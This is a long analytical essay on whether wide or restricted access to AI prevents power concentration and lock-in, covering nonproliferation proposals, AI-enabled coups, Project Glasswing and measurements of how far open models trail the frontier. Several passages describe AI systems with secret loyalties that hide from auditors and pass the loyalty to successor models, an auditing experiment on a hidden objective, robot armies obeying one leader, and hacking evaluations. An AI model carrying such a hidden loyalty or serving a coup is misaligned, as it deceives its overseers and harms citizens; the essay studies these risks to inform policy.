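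In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) explain why rival states might cooperate to keep powerful AI away from everyone else. They think attackers have the advantage in both biological attacks and attacks on infrastructure, because an engineered pathogen spreads faster than a cure can be developed, and power grids and water systems can run for years on unpatched software. Great powers cannot easily deter terrorists, so they share an interest in denying them powerful AI, as they already deny them enriched uranium.

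The proposed controls cover both chips and models. Sellers of advanced chips would need licences that record who receives the chips. The chips could report their location and stop working unless an authority regularly renewed their permission. Governments would agree to prohibit the release of weights for any model with the skills of an expert virologist. Security at AI companies would have to be good enough to keep out well-funded terrorists, but Hendrycks and colleagues think that keeping out a superpower is implausible and that trying to would be harmful.

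They do not want one state or project to control AI. They reject nationalisation, and warn that an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence would provoke other countries to attack it. They think any state that bids for dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project, first by spying and hacking and, if necessary, by bombing data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Like Buterin, they think rivals can restrain a leader, though in their account only the strongest states would do so. They also suggest giving each citizen a key to a share of computing power, so that people could withhold it as workers now withhold labour.

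The paper calls nonproliferation a way to gain time while societies strengthen their defences, not a permanent solution. But it gives no date or test for ending the controls. Whoever can renew a chip's permission can also refuse to, so a government could use the controls against a political opponent's data centre. The balance between the great powers might not last either. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would be dangerously unstable.

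### From controlling weapons to lock-in

Even if all this happened, the world would still not be locked in. Nuclear weapons have been under tight central control since 1945, and governments that held them have changed many times. Bostrom mentions in a note that during the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, the plotters had all three briefcases used to authorise a Soviet nuclear launch. The coup collapsed within days, and the Soviet Union collapsed by the end of the year.

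Bostrom's argument only justifies the power to stop acts that nearly everyone condemns, such as building a plague. To reach lock-in, a regime would first have to turn controls meant for weapons against peaceful opponents. Bostrom suggests that this might be harder if a surveillance system needed permission from several independent bodies to operate. The regime would also need obedient AI in place of soldiers and officials, a way to preserve its aims after its founders died, and a lasting victory over its foreign rivals or a lasting settlement with them.

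Hadshar notes that there may be a long path between seizing one institution, even the American government, and making all the important decisions about the future. AI could shorten that path in a way that nuclear weapons never did, because the AI systems that watch for forbidden weapons could also read citizens' messages and run ministries.

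## The case that lock-in can happen even when many hold AI

Lock-in might still happen even if no disaster or rivalry drives governments to take central control, and dozens of companies and countries continue to hold powerful AI. Some researchers think that factors other than the number of holders decide who has power: whether a ruler's forces can refuse an order, who owns the machines and software that AI depends on, what the strongest powers agree to, and whether anyone still needs human workers.

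### Forces that cannot refuse an order

Even military rulers need people's cooperation to run a country. In the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson mentions a junta in Ghana that eventually handed power back because so many parts of society were unhappy with it and the country could not function without them. He says a regime with sufficiently powerful AI might be able to replace those people.

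Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar develop this point in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They think a small group could seize power even in an established democracy by using AI that surpasses top human experts in areas such as strategy and cyber operations, and that can also do physical work through robots. They consider the danger greatest if a single project leads the field, but still serious with several equally capable companies. They identify three risk factors.

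Singular loyalty means AI systems in the government or the armed forces openly obey one person. Davidson and his co-authors do not expect this by default, because many people would insist on systems that follow the law. But a president, as commander-in-chief, could argue that military AI, like existing weapons, should simply be under the president's command, and the threat of war could end the debate early. Developers might also train a system to obey both the law and the president without specifying which takes priority.

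An AI system with a secret loyalty appears to serve its institution while working for somebody else, as a spy does. The person most likely to create one is an executive at a leading AI company. If AI systems had taken over the company's research, they could build the loyalty into their successors, which could pass it on in turn until governments bought systems that had it.

Exclusive access means a few people have far more capable AI than everyone else. Rising costs could reduce the number of leading developers. Executives at those developers might keep the strongest systems to themselves once AI had replaced the researchers who need them today.

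Public access to AI would do most about exclusive access. Davidson and his co-authors agree that if everyone had the same capabilities, a small group would find it hard to take over a country, because others could keep it in check. But the public would need the best systems, and developers already use models internally for months before releasing them. If AI speeds up its own development, a few months could become an enormous gap. (For the most dangerous capabilities, the three would share access with chosen overseers instead of the public.)

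Public access would help a little against secret loyalty. Auditors may miss a hidden loyalty because their own AI is weaker than the developer's, so better public models would help them detect it. Davidson also points out that a company would have to worry about someone finding the loyalty years later with a new test. Publishing the weights would let many more people look, although a ministry might be running a different version from the public one.

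Wide access to AI would do almost nothing to prevent singular loyalty, in which the army's robots obey one leader. Citizens cannot install their own AI on those robots. Their AI can analyse what the government does and recommend something else, but it has no legal authority to act. Davidson thinks a leader could seize power this way without exclusive access to AI, since someone whom the robots obey has little need of brilliant strategic advice. A partly automated army could be enough, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the other soldiers believed the outcome was already settled.

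However, somebody has to install the loyal systems first, which may take years. Zershaaneh Qureshi, interviewing Hadshar for 80,000 Hours, objected that armies buy new technology slowly and that existing suppliers resist being replaced. Hadshar replied that the Manhattan Project took only four or five years. She would worry more about a long delay followed by a sudden rush than about a steady pace, because the army would have had little practice at vetting AI.

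Wide access could matter a great deal during those years. Davidson describes how elected leaders in countries such as Venezuela and Hungary gradually removed the checks on their power, even though their opponents fought back. A leader with much better AI than those opponents would have a large advantage. Courts, journalists and opposition parties with comparable AI could deny the leader that advantage, but only while the outcome still depended on politics. Legal arguments would matter much less once loyal machines had replaced the soldiers.

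### Free models on other people's machines

Companies can also keep their power after AI models are openly released. The technology-policy consultants Slater and Masiello (2023), in *Will Open Source AI Shift Power from ‘Big Tech’?*, point to earlier open software. Anyone can use the Android phone system's code, yet Google keeps significant control over its development, and governments around the world have accused the company of abusing its position. A few companies still dominate the browser market, even though people can choose the open-source browser Firefox. Open AI models are also harder to change than open-source programs. A programmer can rewrite any part of an open-source program, but someone who adapts an open model is stuck with many of the choices its maker made in pre-training.

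Raffi Krikorian, a supporter of open models, makes a more recent version of this argument. He is chief technology officer of Mozilla, which signed the July open letter. In *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, Krikorian (2026) argues that power is moving from models to the "harness", the software around a model that determines what it can look up, remember and do. The same open model can run a telephone scam or a nurse's advice line, depending on the harness. He compares the model's users to farmers who bought their tractors outright while the manufacturer kept control of the software. If an assistant has stored years of someone's email and travel plans, that person may find it hard to leave, even if the model inside is free to download.

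Krikorian cites Mozilla's estimate that open models do about a third of the world's AI work but collect only about 4% of the money. He takes the gap as a sign that the closed software around the models captures the value. But the same figures could also mean that competition has made open models cheap, which is what their supporters want.

Ownership of compute may matter more than the model or the harness. Hadshar notes that even a billionaire finds it hard to turn money into human labour, because people have particular skills and refuse some tasks, and very large organisations become inefficient. With AI, anyone who can pay for more chips can run more copies of the same free model, and the copies will do whatever work their owner chooses.

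Slater and Masiello argue that models from smaller developers may still satisfy most users even if a few large companies have better ones, because in many markets a product only has to be good enough. Krikorian thinks users can protect themselves from lock-in through the harness if developers choose open software, store the assistant's memory in a portable format and keep a second model ready. He recalls that early internet developers chose open standards over closed services such as AOL.

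This is a good answer for a clinic that wants help with its medical notes, but a poor one for anyone in direct conflict with the owner of a huge data centre, because the outcome of a conflict depends on relative strength. Still, a concentrated market is far from lock-in, since courts can break up a company and customers can leave it. For their advantage to become permanent, the owners of chips and software would first have to use their position to disable their rivals or capture the governments that could restrain them.

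### Powers that freeze the world together

Rivals with their own chips and armies could still lock in the future by agreement. MacAskill, writing for Forethought, describes how two countries could sign a treaty and design all their military and police AI to uphold it. Each would verify this by examining the neural weights of the other's systems, which would require a much better understanding of neural networks than anyone has now. Governments can choose to abandon an ordinary treaty, but a later government that wanted to withdraw from this one would find that its own forces refused to help. Both countries might still welcome the arrangement because it could spare them the damage of war and economic conflict.

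Even without a treaty, the same thing could happen if defence became so much stronger than attack that nobody could take anything by force. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill argues that if whoever holds a star system can always defend it, the first division of the stars could last indefinitely. Owners might trade or give away some systems, but the eventual distribution would still depend heavily on who started with what. On Earth, equally strong defences would protect every regime from invasion. A government could then lock in its own constitution without seeking to rule its neighbours.

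This complicates Buterin's plan to speed up defensive technology, because defences that help many independent states survive could also keep all their rulers in office. Whether they did would depend largely on whom the technology protects. Encryption can protect citizens from their own government, whereas a missile shield protects the government along with everyone else.

Strong defence might also preserve a very unequal division. In a November 2026 Forethought podcast episode, Davidson and the researcher Avi Parrack discussed why SpaceX could give the United States about 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying, and whether America could then lock its rivals out of space. Rivals could respond with jamming, hacking, ground-based lasers or strikes on launch sites, so defence might not dominate in the early years. Parrack expects America to build the capability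 to break nuclear deterrence through dominance in space, but to hold back from using it.

Values could become fixed without any government deciding to fix them. MacAskill expects that people will eventually be able to choose the preferences of their children, their future selves and the AI minds they create. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances largely because older scientists die and younger ones with better ideas replace them. If moral progress works the same way, a society could end it by making each new generation agree with the last. Millions of families and companies could each contribute to this without any of them controlling the others.

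One reader of MacAskill's summary doubted that the result would be so stable. If several undying institutions had conflicting values, they might go on fighting, and natural selection among them could leave the future no more settled than the evolution of life on Earth. This objection is serious if the institutions can still destroy each other, but much weaker if defence dominates. Nobody knows whether defence will dominate, or for how long.

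A frozen balance would also preserve more variety than a single world ruler. If the surviving powers disagreed about a great deal, it would be a milder form of value lock-in under the definition in *AGI and Lock-in*, though this would do little to help people living under the worst of them. MacAskill is not confident that these developments will occur. He estimates that events this century will remove about a third of the expected variance in the value of the future, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI taking power from people.

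### Competition that leaves people behind

Human influence could also disappear even if nobody wanted it to. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) begins with the reasons why economies, states and cultures serve people. Sometimes people steer these systems on purpose, by voting, striking or boycotting. More often, the systems serve people because they cannot run without them. In the United States, payment for labour has stayed at around 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70%. Someone can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas earn their living by supplying it, and the customer earns a wage too. If AI did all this work, money would no longer flow mainly to workers, and businesses would have less reason to provide what workers want.

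Competition would push companies and governments to hand decisions over to AI. A company that has people check every decision is likely to lose business to one that lets AI decide. Governments face similar pressure to keep their armies and administrations competitive with those of other countries. People also have less reason to train for jobs they expect AI to take, which makes them easier to replace. Wide access to AI would not relieve this pressure and might increase it, because each new competitor with capable AI could undercut those that keep people in charge.

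Drago and Laine worry mainly about powerful people who no longer need everyone else. Kulveit and colleagues think the powerful could lose control too, because AI labour would be too fast and complex for them to oversee. In their milder scenario, people remain prosperous through investments or state payments but have less and less say in what the economy is for. In the harsher one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until they struggle to afford necessities. Culture could also come to harm people, because an ideology that ruined its human followers would no longer die out with them if AI systems kept spreading it among themselves.

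Kulveit and colleagues argue that having the state tax AI companies and share out the money would only move the problem to the state, because citizens would come to depend on a government that no longer depended on their taxes. Hadshar imagines an America in which elections continue, but the parties choose candidates with the help of biased AI from big technology companies. The candidates compete to offer the best handouts, while a few oligarchs decide on foreign policy and investment.

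Qureshi objected that democracies already give the vote to retired and unemployed people, so political rights do not depend on being useful. Hadshar agreed that a country like America would probably not take away the vote but doubted that voting would still decide much. Norway has remained democratic despite its oil, perhaps because its institutions were strong before the money arrived. But Hadshar estimates that oil provides only about 30% of the Norwegian state's revenue, compared with about 70% in the Gulf states and 90% in Equatorial Guinea. She expects AI to eventually supply nearly all of every state's revenue, which no democracy has ever experienced.

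The philosopher Petr Jedlička objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that in such stories each loss of influence leads only to further losses, and society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. In the past, people have fought over new technologies and changed their course. The expectation of advanced AI might itself provoke a backlash, just as a false rumour that a bank is failing can start the run that ruins it. Jedlička calls such an upheaval a "social singularity".

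He is right that the process is not inevitable, and measured by payment for labour, it had hardly begun when Kulveit and colleagues wrote. But they do consider resistance, and they expect companies to spend their growing wealth on influencing politics and public opinion. They also think AI policing could stop protests before they have any effect. The disagreement is therefore largely about timing, because a general strike has power only while employers need workers. Even a successful movement in one country would face competition from countries that had handed more over to AI. It would therefore want an agreement binding all of them, perhaps enforced by AI systems, and that agreement might itself be very hard to undo.

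### Necessary, perhaps, but not sufficient

If one power has uncontested superiority, nobody outside it can stop it from making its rule permanent. Avoiding that kind of lock-in may therefore require many surviving actors, unless the dominant power is under firm democratic control. But their survival would not prevent every kind of lock-in. Foreign rivals cannot make a president's robots refuse an order, and they will not resist a treaty they helped write. They may even make a government feel it must replace its own people. To protect against these dangers, wide access would have to give people some power over their governments and employers that lasts after their labour has lost its value.

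## The case for sharing AI with chosen parties instead of everyone

Some people who worry about concentrated power would still rather not give every capability to the public. They want several strong holders of AI, such as rival companies, legislatures, auditors and allied governments, who can watch each other and step in if one tries to take over. Most capabilities would go to everybody, some would reach the public later, and a few would stay with chosen institutions. If this worked, it would keep Buterin's balance of power without giving Bostrom's "apocalyptic residual" the means to make a plague.

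### Which remedy stops which concentration

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar give the most detailed version of this case in their Forethought report on AI-enabled coups. They weigh what the public might do with an AI capability against what one person might do as its only owner.

| Capability | Who should have it |
|---|---|
| Designing weapons | Few users, with several government bodies overseeing them |
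| Finding and exploiting software flaws | People who secure critical systems first, others later |
| Research on AI itself | Employees from several of the developer's teams, and outside auditors |
| Political strategy and general office work | The public if possible; otherwise auditors, journalists, all political parties and foreign governments |

Sharing AI with chosen parties is a remedy for exclusive access. The three authors want trusted outsiders to have the same level of access as the head of state and the developer's executives. They add that one party could still have exclusive access in practice if it held most of the compute needed to get the best out of a shared model.

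Buying military AI from several independent providers is meant to stop secret loyalties. If three companies each supply a third of an army's robots, an executive who has corrupted one company's systems controls only that third. A third might still be enough for a coup, since some coups have needed only a few battalions. The providers must also design their robots independently. If all three use the same developer's AI to design them, that developer could corrupt the whole army.

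Even ten providers would not help if all the robots openly obeyed a president. The report proposes dividing command to address this danger, singular loyalty. Each human officer could control a small group of robots, or large operations could require approval from several officials, with a court able to veto unlawful orders. More tentatively, it suggests banning autonomous weapons from firing on a country's own citizens.

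Oversight of AI projects would mainly restrain company executives, who could otherwise build up a secret lead or insert a secret loyalty into a model. Developers would tell legislators from all major parties what their models, including unreleased ones, can do, who uses them and with how much compute. Auditors would need to do more than query the model. In an experiment that the report cites, researchers gave a model a hidden objective and asked several teams to find it. The teams that could examine the training data succeeded, while a team that could only query the model failed.

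For similar reasons, the authors oppose merging a country's AI projects into one unless other dangers make it necessary. The staff of a sole project would know far more than anyone else about hiding loyalties in AI systems, so nobody outside could reliably check their work. If a merger happened anyway, the authors would want courts, legislators and ideally allied countries to oversee the project, and several companies to sell access to its models.

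They admit that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards. But a government cannot rewrite a supplier's contract on its own, and other powerful people would have reason to resist losing their share of control. The authors also think many potential usurpers would act only if an easy chance arose. That is plausible, but the safeguards would offer less protection against a determined leader who already commands the police and can threaten the supplier.

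### A head start for defenders

Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, supports sharing in stages for a different reason. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), she accepts that AI could soon help terrorists carry out catastrophic attacks, but doubts that governments can keep such abilities from them indefinitely.

Restricting access gets harder over time because matching any particular level of ability gets cheaper, even as training the best model gets more expensive. Suppose a model that can help a novice make smallpox costs $100 million to train, and the price falls tenfold every year (both numbers are invented). Three years later, it costs $100,000. Toner compares this to a world in which an atomic bomb needed less uranium every year. Inspectors could start by watching a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch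 anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Nuclear nonproliferation has taken decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation even with uranium as a physical bottleneck, according to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute.

Toner therefore wants society to prepare during the "adaptation buffer", her term for the period between a capability's first appearance in a frontier model and its wide availability. Much of this preparation does not require AI. Governments could help power and water companies improve their security against hacking, and software makers could build the new abilities into defensive tools before attackers get them. Governments could also guard against engineered diseases by screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring outbreaks, and funding vaccines and drugs that work against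 many pathogens.

Society can lengthen the buffer by delaying open release for months or a few years, or by forecasting dangerous abilities sooner. In 2025, Toner thought the buffer had already begun for AI that helps novices make known pathogens. She does not promise that the time will be enough, because AI might improve too fast, or someone might find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. Her argument is also compatible with controls on frontier AI, such as limits on selling chips for the very largest data centres.

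### Project Glasswing

Anthropic tried something close to this in April 2026. Its model Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The company gave only selected organisations access, so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar models. Anthropic's announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), named 11 partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and Microsoft. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use.

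Anthropic chose the recipients. In June it added about 150 organizations from more than 15 countries, in fields such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most of these new members, a major attack could affect over 100 million people. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Anthropic was not entirely free to choose, since the White House had opposed an earlier plan to widen access to a total of 120 companies, according to The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026).

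The project was very good at finding flaws. It found a 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system that let an attacker remotely crash any machine running it. By May 22, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla, testing the same model, fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Anthropic's previous best model. By October, the project had verified at least 129,000 flaws, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026).

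Repairs went much more slowly. Anthropic was also scanning open-source software, much of which volunteers maintain. By late May it had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers, who had patched 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. The security expert Bruce Schneier found the data "fishy" and, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, criticised the company for withholding details. Anthropic said that publishing an unrepaired flaw would help attackers, and that maintainers were still well within the usual 90 days for fixing one.

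More time did not solve the problem. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings that Anthropic had reported by November, of which only 217 were marked as fixed. Since September, the totals had risen by nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes. The count of fixes must leave out a good deal of work that organisations did on their own code, because Mozilla's fixes alone exceed it. But Anthropic itself wrote in October that the project had not yet reduced cyber risk sufficiently.

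A weaker model that more people could use did well by comparison. Within three weeks of releasing Claude Security, a tool for its business customers, Anthropic reported that those customers had used its Opus 4.7 model to patch over 2,100 flaws. The companies were repairing their own code, so they did not have to wait for volunteers. For this kind of defence, having people ready to make repairs seems to matter at least as much as having the best model.

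Anthropic has since widened access in stages. In June, it released Fable 5, a public version of the model that blocks much cybersecurity work. From August, business customers could have Mythos 5 scan their code and suggest patches, but could not give it their own instructions. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that a criminal can do much less with a finished patch than with the model. This access is also very limited, because customers cannot use the model for anything else.

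### Anthropic's terms for open weights

In his July statement, Amodei applies similar reasoning to open-weight models and calls those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He sees no security benefit in stopping American businesses from using Chinese models, since legitimate businesses are unlikely to be run by terrorists or criminals. Instead, Anthropic wants the United States to stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to act against industrial-scale distillation. It also wants mandatory safety testing before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

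The tests would check whether a model can help with cyber or biological attacks and whether it shows signs of pursuing its own goals. Amodei is particularly worried about biology because he thinks a capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with easily available materials, while defending against it would take years. Testing would have to be worldwide, and he thinks China might agree because it also has reason to fear biological attacks.

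The same test could still affect open and closed models differently. A closed model with dangerous abilities might pass because its provider blocks dangerous requests. Users can remove such safeguards from an open model, so it might have to lack those abilities altogether to pass. Amodei mentions research on training methods that could make open models safer, but unless these work, testing would probably limit how capable open releases could be while closed models kept improving. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that critics such as David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, suspect that extra scrutiny would entrench the largest companies.

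### A research commons

Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, takes the danger of biological weapons seriously but objects to letting a few companies decide who may work on advanced AI, which he calls a "permissioned frontier" in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*. His example is a policy under which Anthropic could quietly worsen its model's answers when a user seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers complained, but Konwinski still objects that the company thought the decision was its own to make.

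He proposes a research commons, a shared institution with public and philanthropic funding, frontier-scale compute and access to the best models. Scientists from universities and industry could work there without joining a private laboratory. He hopes to follow the example of the internet, whose designers kept its basic protocols open so that anyone could build on them without permission.

Unlike Glasswing, a commons would spread the ability to build a model and not just to use one. In the earlier model of a leader and a follower, this would raise *h*, the rate at which the follower improves through its own work. A commons could also train experts outside the companies to look for a secret loyalty. But training a new frontier model costs billions of dollars, and Konwinski concedes that even a well-funded commons could not match the largest companies' budgets. He hopes limited resources will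 push its researchers towards ideas that the companies overlook. He does not say whether the commons would publish a model that could hack as well as Mythos. Its managers might face much the same choice as Anthropic.

### The power to choose

Whoever chooses the recipients gains power, even if they choose well. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), while OpenAI was vetting security researchers for a less restricted version of GPT-5.5. A security firm with early access might build products that its competitors cannot match. Anthropic and OpenAI also make money from this limited access.

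Large incumbents got access first. Apple and Microsoft had Mythos in April, and Hale (2026), in *BT becomes first UK firm to join Anthropic Project Glasswing*, reports the telecoms company's entry in June. In October, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced a programme whose lowest tier is now open to applications from independent researchers. This order made sense for defending software, because repairing widely used code protects the most people. But anyone choosing institutions to restrain a would-be ruler would choose differently. Courts, newspapers and opposition parties maintain little critical software, while Amazon, Google and Microsoft have a stake in Anthropic's success because they sell its models through their cloud services.

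The best argument for sharing AI with chosen parties is that a dozen capable institutions may restrain someone trying to consolidate power better than millions of weak users could. Suppose, for illustration, that twelve auditors can examine a developer's training data, and each has a 30% chance of finding a secret loyalty. If they work independently, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.7¹², or about 99%. A million ordinary users with a one-in-100-million chance each would together find it about 1% of the time. The argument seems right for tasks that need deep access and rare skill, but it is much weaker if the auditors are not independent. If all twelve rely on the same tools from the developer, they may all miss the same thing, and the chance that any of them finds the loyalty could fall to nearly 30%.

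A dozen institutions are also easier to threaten or buy than a million people with saved copies of a model. Glasswing's members had only hosted access to Mythos, not copies, and they lost it when export controls took the model offline in June.

Early access may also give its recipients a lasting advantage. If the same organisations receive each new capability a year early, they stay a year ahead even though the public eventually gets everything. An independent body that chose recipients by published rules could reduce this danger. Anthropic suggested in April that such a body might be the right one to run projects like Glasswing, but in October applications still went to Anthropic.

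Limiting access to chosen recipients is hardest to justify for AI abilities such as political strategy and legal analysis. Davidson and his co-authors think wide release of these abilities is unlikely to be catastrophic, and no committee could list in advance every journalist, local official or campaigner who might need them to oppose a government.

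## How far open models trail the frontier, and whether the gap matters

The lag is the time between the best closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model, which anyone can download, matching it. Early access to a powerful model is more valuable when the lag is longer. The case for wide access depends on the lag staying short, while the case for giving defenders a head start depends on it being long enough for them to use. Several groups measured the lag in 2025 and 2026, and their estimates range from about two months to about ten.

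### The measurements

The research group Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) into one number called the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025, the group found that open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average since 2023. It later estimated a gap of four months for January to May 2026. This is weak evidence that the gap is widening, because the first estimate had a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months and Epoch AI changed its method between the two estimates.

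*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used a similar index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. On December 3, 2026, the leading open model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier.

Other groups measured the lag in hacking ability specifically. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), put it at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The best open model AISI tested was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models from four months earlier. In simulated company networks, where a model must carry out a long attack alone, it got as far as a closed model from almost seven months earlier. AISI considers the second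 result weaker evidence because it had only a few such networks. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a lag of six to seven months on its own hacking index, with the newer GLM-5.3 as the best open model.

Models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip take longer to match the frontier. Epoch estimated in 2025 that they do so within a year.

### Why the results differ

The measured gap depends much on who chose the tests. DeepSeek's own results showed its open-weight V4 Pro matching closed models about two months old. The American government's testing centre, CAISI, committed to its benchmarks in advance, including some that are not public, and found the same model about eight months behind.

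Some public tests have become too easy to show a gap. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% on a set of school math competition problems and GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite software in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Epoch suspects that open developers also tune their models more aggressively to public tests. Across 17 benchmarks in 2026, open models trailed the frontier by roughly four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones.

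The private results may slightly exaggerate the gap. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured host can make a model perform worse. AISI also thinks its own tests slightly underestimated the open models, because it did not try to maximize their performance.

The estimated lag also depends on the rule for deciding when one model has caught up with another. Epoch counts an open model as level with a closed one if the closed one is not significantly better. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 came out in April 2026 with a score of 151.6, slightly below the 153.5 that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored five months earlier. The difference is small enough that Kimi might be as good. If Epoch required the open model to score higher, its estimate of the average lag for 2026 would rise from four months to six.

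The choice of measurement date can add another month to the estimated gap. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the frontier when Moonshot published its weights on November 4, and the gap then grew by a day every day. Launch-day figures therefore make open models look closer to the frontier than an average over the whole year does.

Even for a single model, the gap varies widely between skills. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that when Kimi K3 appeared in July, it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at building the visible parts of websites. On Raschka's general measure, it was 95 days behind when its weights came out. It did much worse at hacking. For the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the two institutes gave models 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. The best closed models turned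 20 of them, on average, into attacks that let the attacker run any code, while Kimi K3 didn't manage this with any of them.

The institutes tested the closed models with their providers' external safeguards switched off. The public gets these models with the safeguards on, so for someone who wants to find software flaws, the best open model may be closer to the best available closed one than it was in these tests. A developer's own staff can use the models without those safeguards, so the comparison without them is more relevant to the question of dominance.

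### The models outsiders have not seen

All of these measurements count from when outsiders can test or use a closed model, but its developer may have had it for months by then. If a company uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, and an open model matches it four months after the release, the true lag is seven months. Epoch gives unreleased models as one reason its estimate may be too low, and Raschka makes the same point about his.

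So the published figures probably all underestimate how far downloadable models trail the best models in existence. Open developers also have unreleased models, which might make Moonshot a stronger rival to Anthropic than the published lag implies, but those models don't help a newspaper or a small country that has to wait for the weights.

Nobody outside the companies can say how many months to add. METR, an independent evaluator, studied Anthropic with inside access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative because it might help other developers go faster.

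Secrecy could also lengthen the lag. If a company kept its best model for its own use, its followers could not distil it. They might then fall further behind just when the leader's advantage was growing fastest, and public measurements would not show the wider gap.

### From months to an advantage

How much a four-month lag matters depends on how fast the leader is improving. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, METR, 2026) measures the length of the tasks, mostly in software, that models can complete with a 50% success rate. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled person. The paper reports that the length models can handle doubles about every 3.6 months, and that the best public models now reach up to 27 hours.

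If the follower is *l* months behind and the doubling time is *T* months, the leader can handle tasks longer by a factor of

*A* = 2^(*l*/*T*).

With a lag of four months and a doubling time of 3.6 months, *A* is about 2.2. When the leader can complete 27-hour tasks, the follower can complete tasks of about 12.5 hours. If the doubling time fell to one month and the lag stayed the same, the leader's tasks would be 16 times as long as the follower's.

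| Lag | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 2 months | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8 | 2.8 | 8 |
| 4 months | 2.2 | 4 | 16 |
| 7 months | 3.8 | 11 | 128 |
| 10 months | 6.9 | 32 | 1,024 |

At today's pace, a three-month lag puts open models behind by a factor of 1.8 and a ten-month lag by a factor of 6.9, so the disagreement between the two estimates is tolerable. With monthly doubling, the disagreement would be enormous, because the factors would be 8 and 1,024.

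The lag can shrink even as the leader's advantage grows. If the lag falls from eight months to five while the doubling time falls from eight months to four, the leader's advantage rises from a factor of 2 to about 2.4. This makes AISI's finding of a shorter lag in hacking hard to interpret. The institute also reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both released in April 2026, brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it has seen. It warns that its results do not predict whether open models will repeat those jumps.

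A team with a weaker model can sometimes break a long job into shorter ones, have people check the pieces, and retry when it fails, so a model that can handle tasks twice as long is not simply twice as strong. In the same joint British and American test, Kimi K3 had to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. It succeeded in one attempt out of ten, while the two best closed models succeeded in six and seven. If attempts are independent, 20 of them would give Kimi K3 an 88% chance of at least one success.

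Retries can also be cheap. AISI estimated that, at the developers' advertised prices, one long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so about 70 attempts with DeepSeek's model would cost as much as one with Anthropic's. But a real company might notice the first failed break-in, and retrying helps little if the model lacks an essential skill. For that reason, Kimi K3's score of zero out of 41 is more worrying for a follower than its average of 17 steps out of 32.

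### When a lead of months could be decisive

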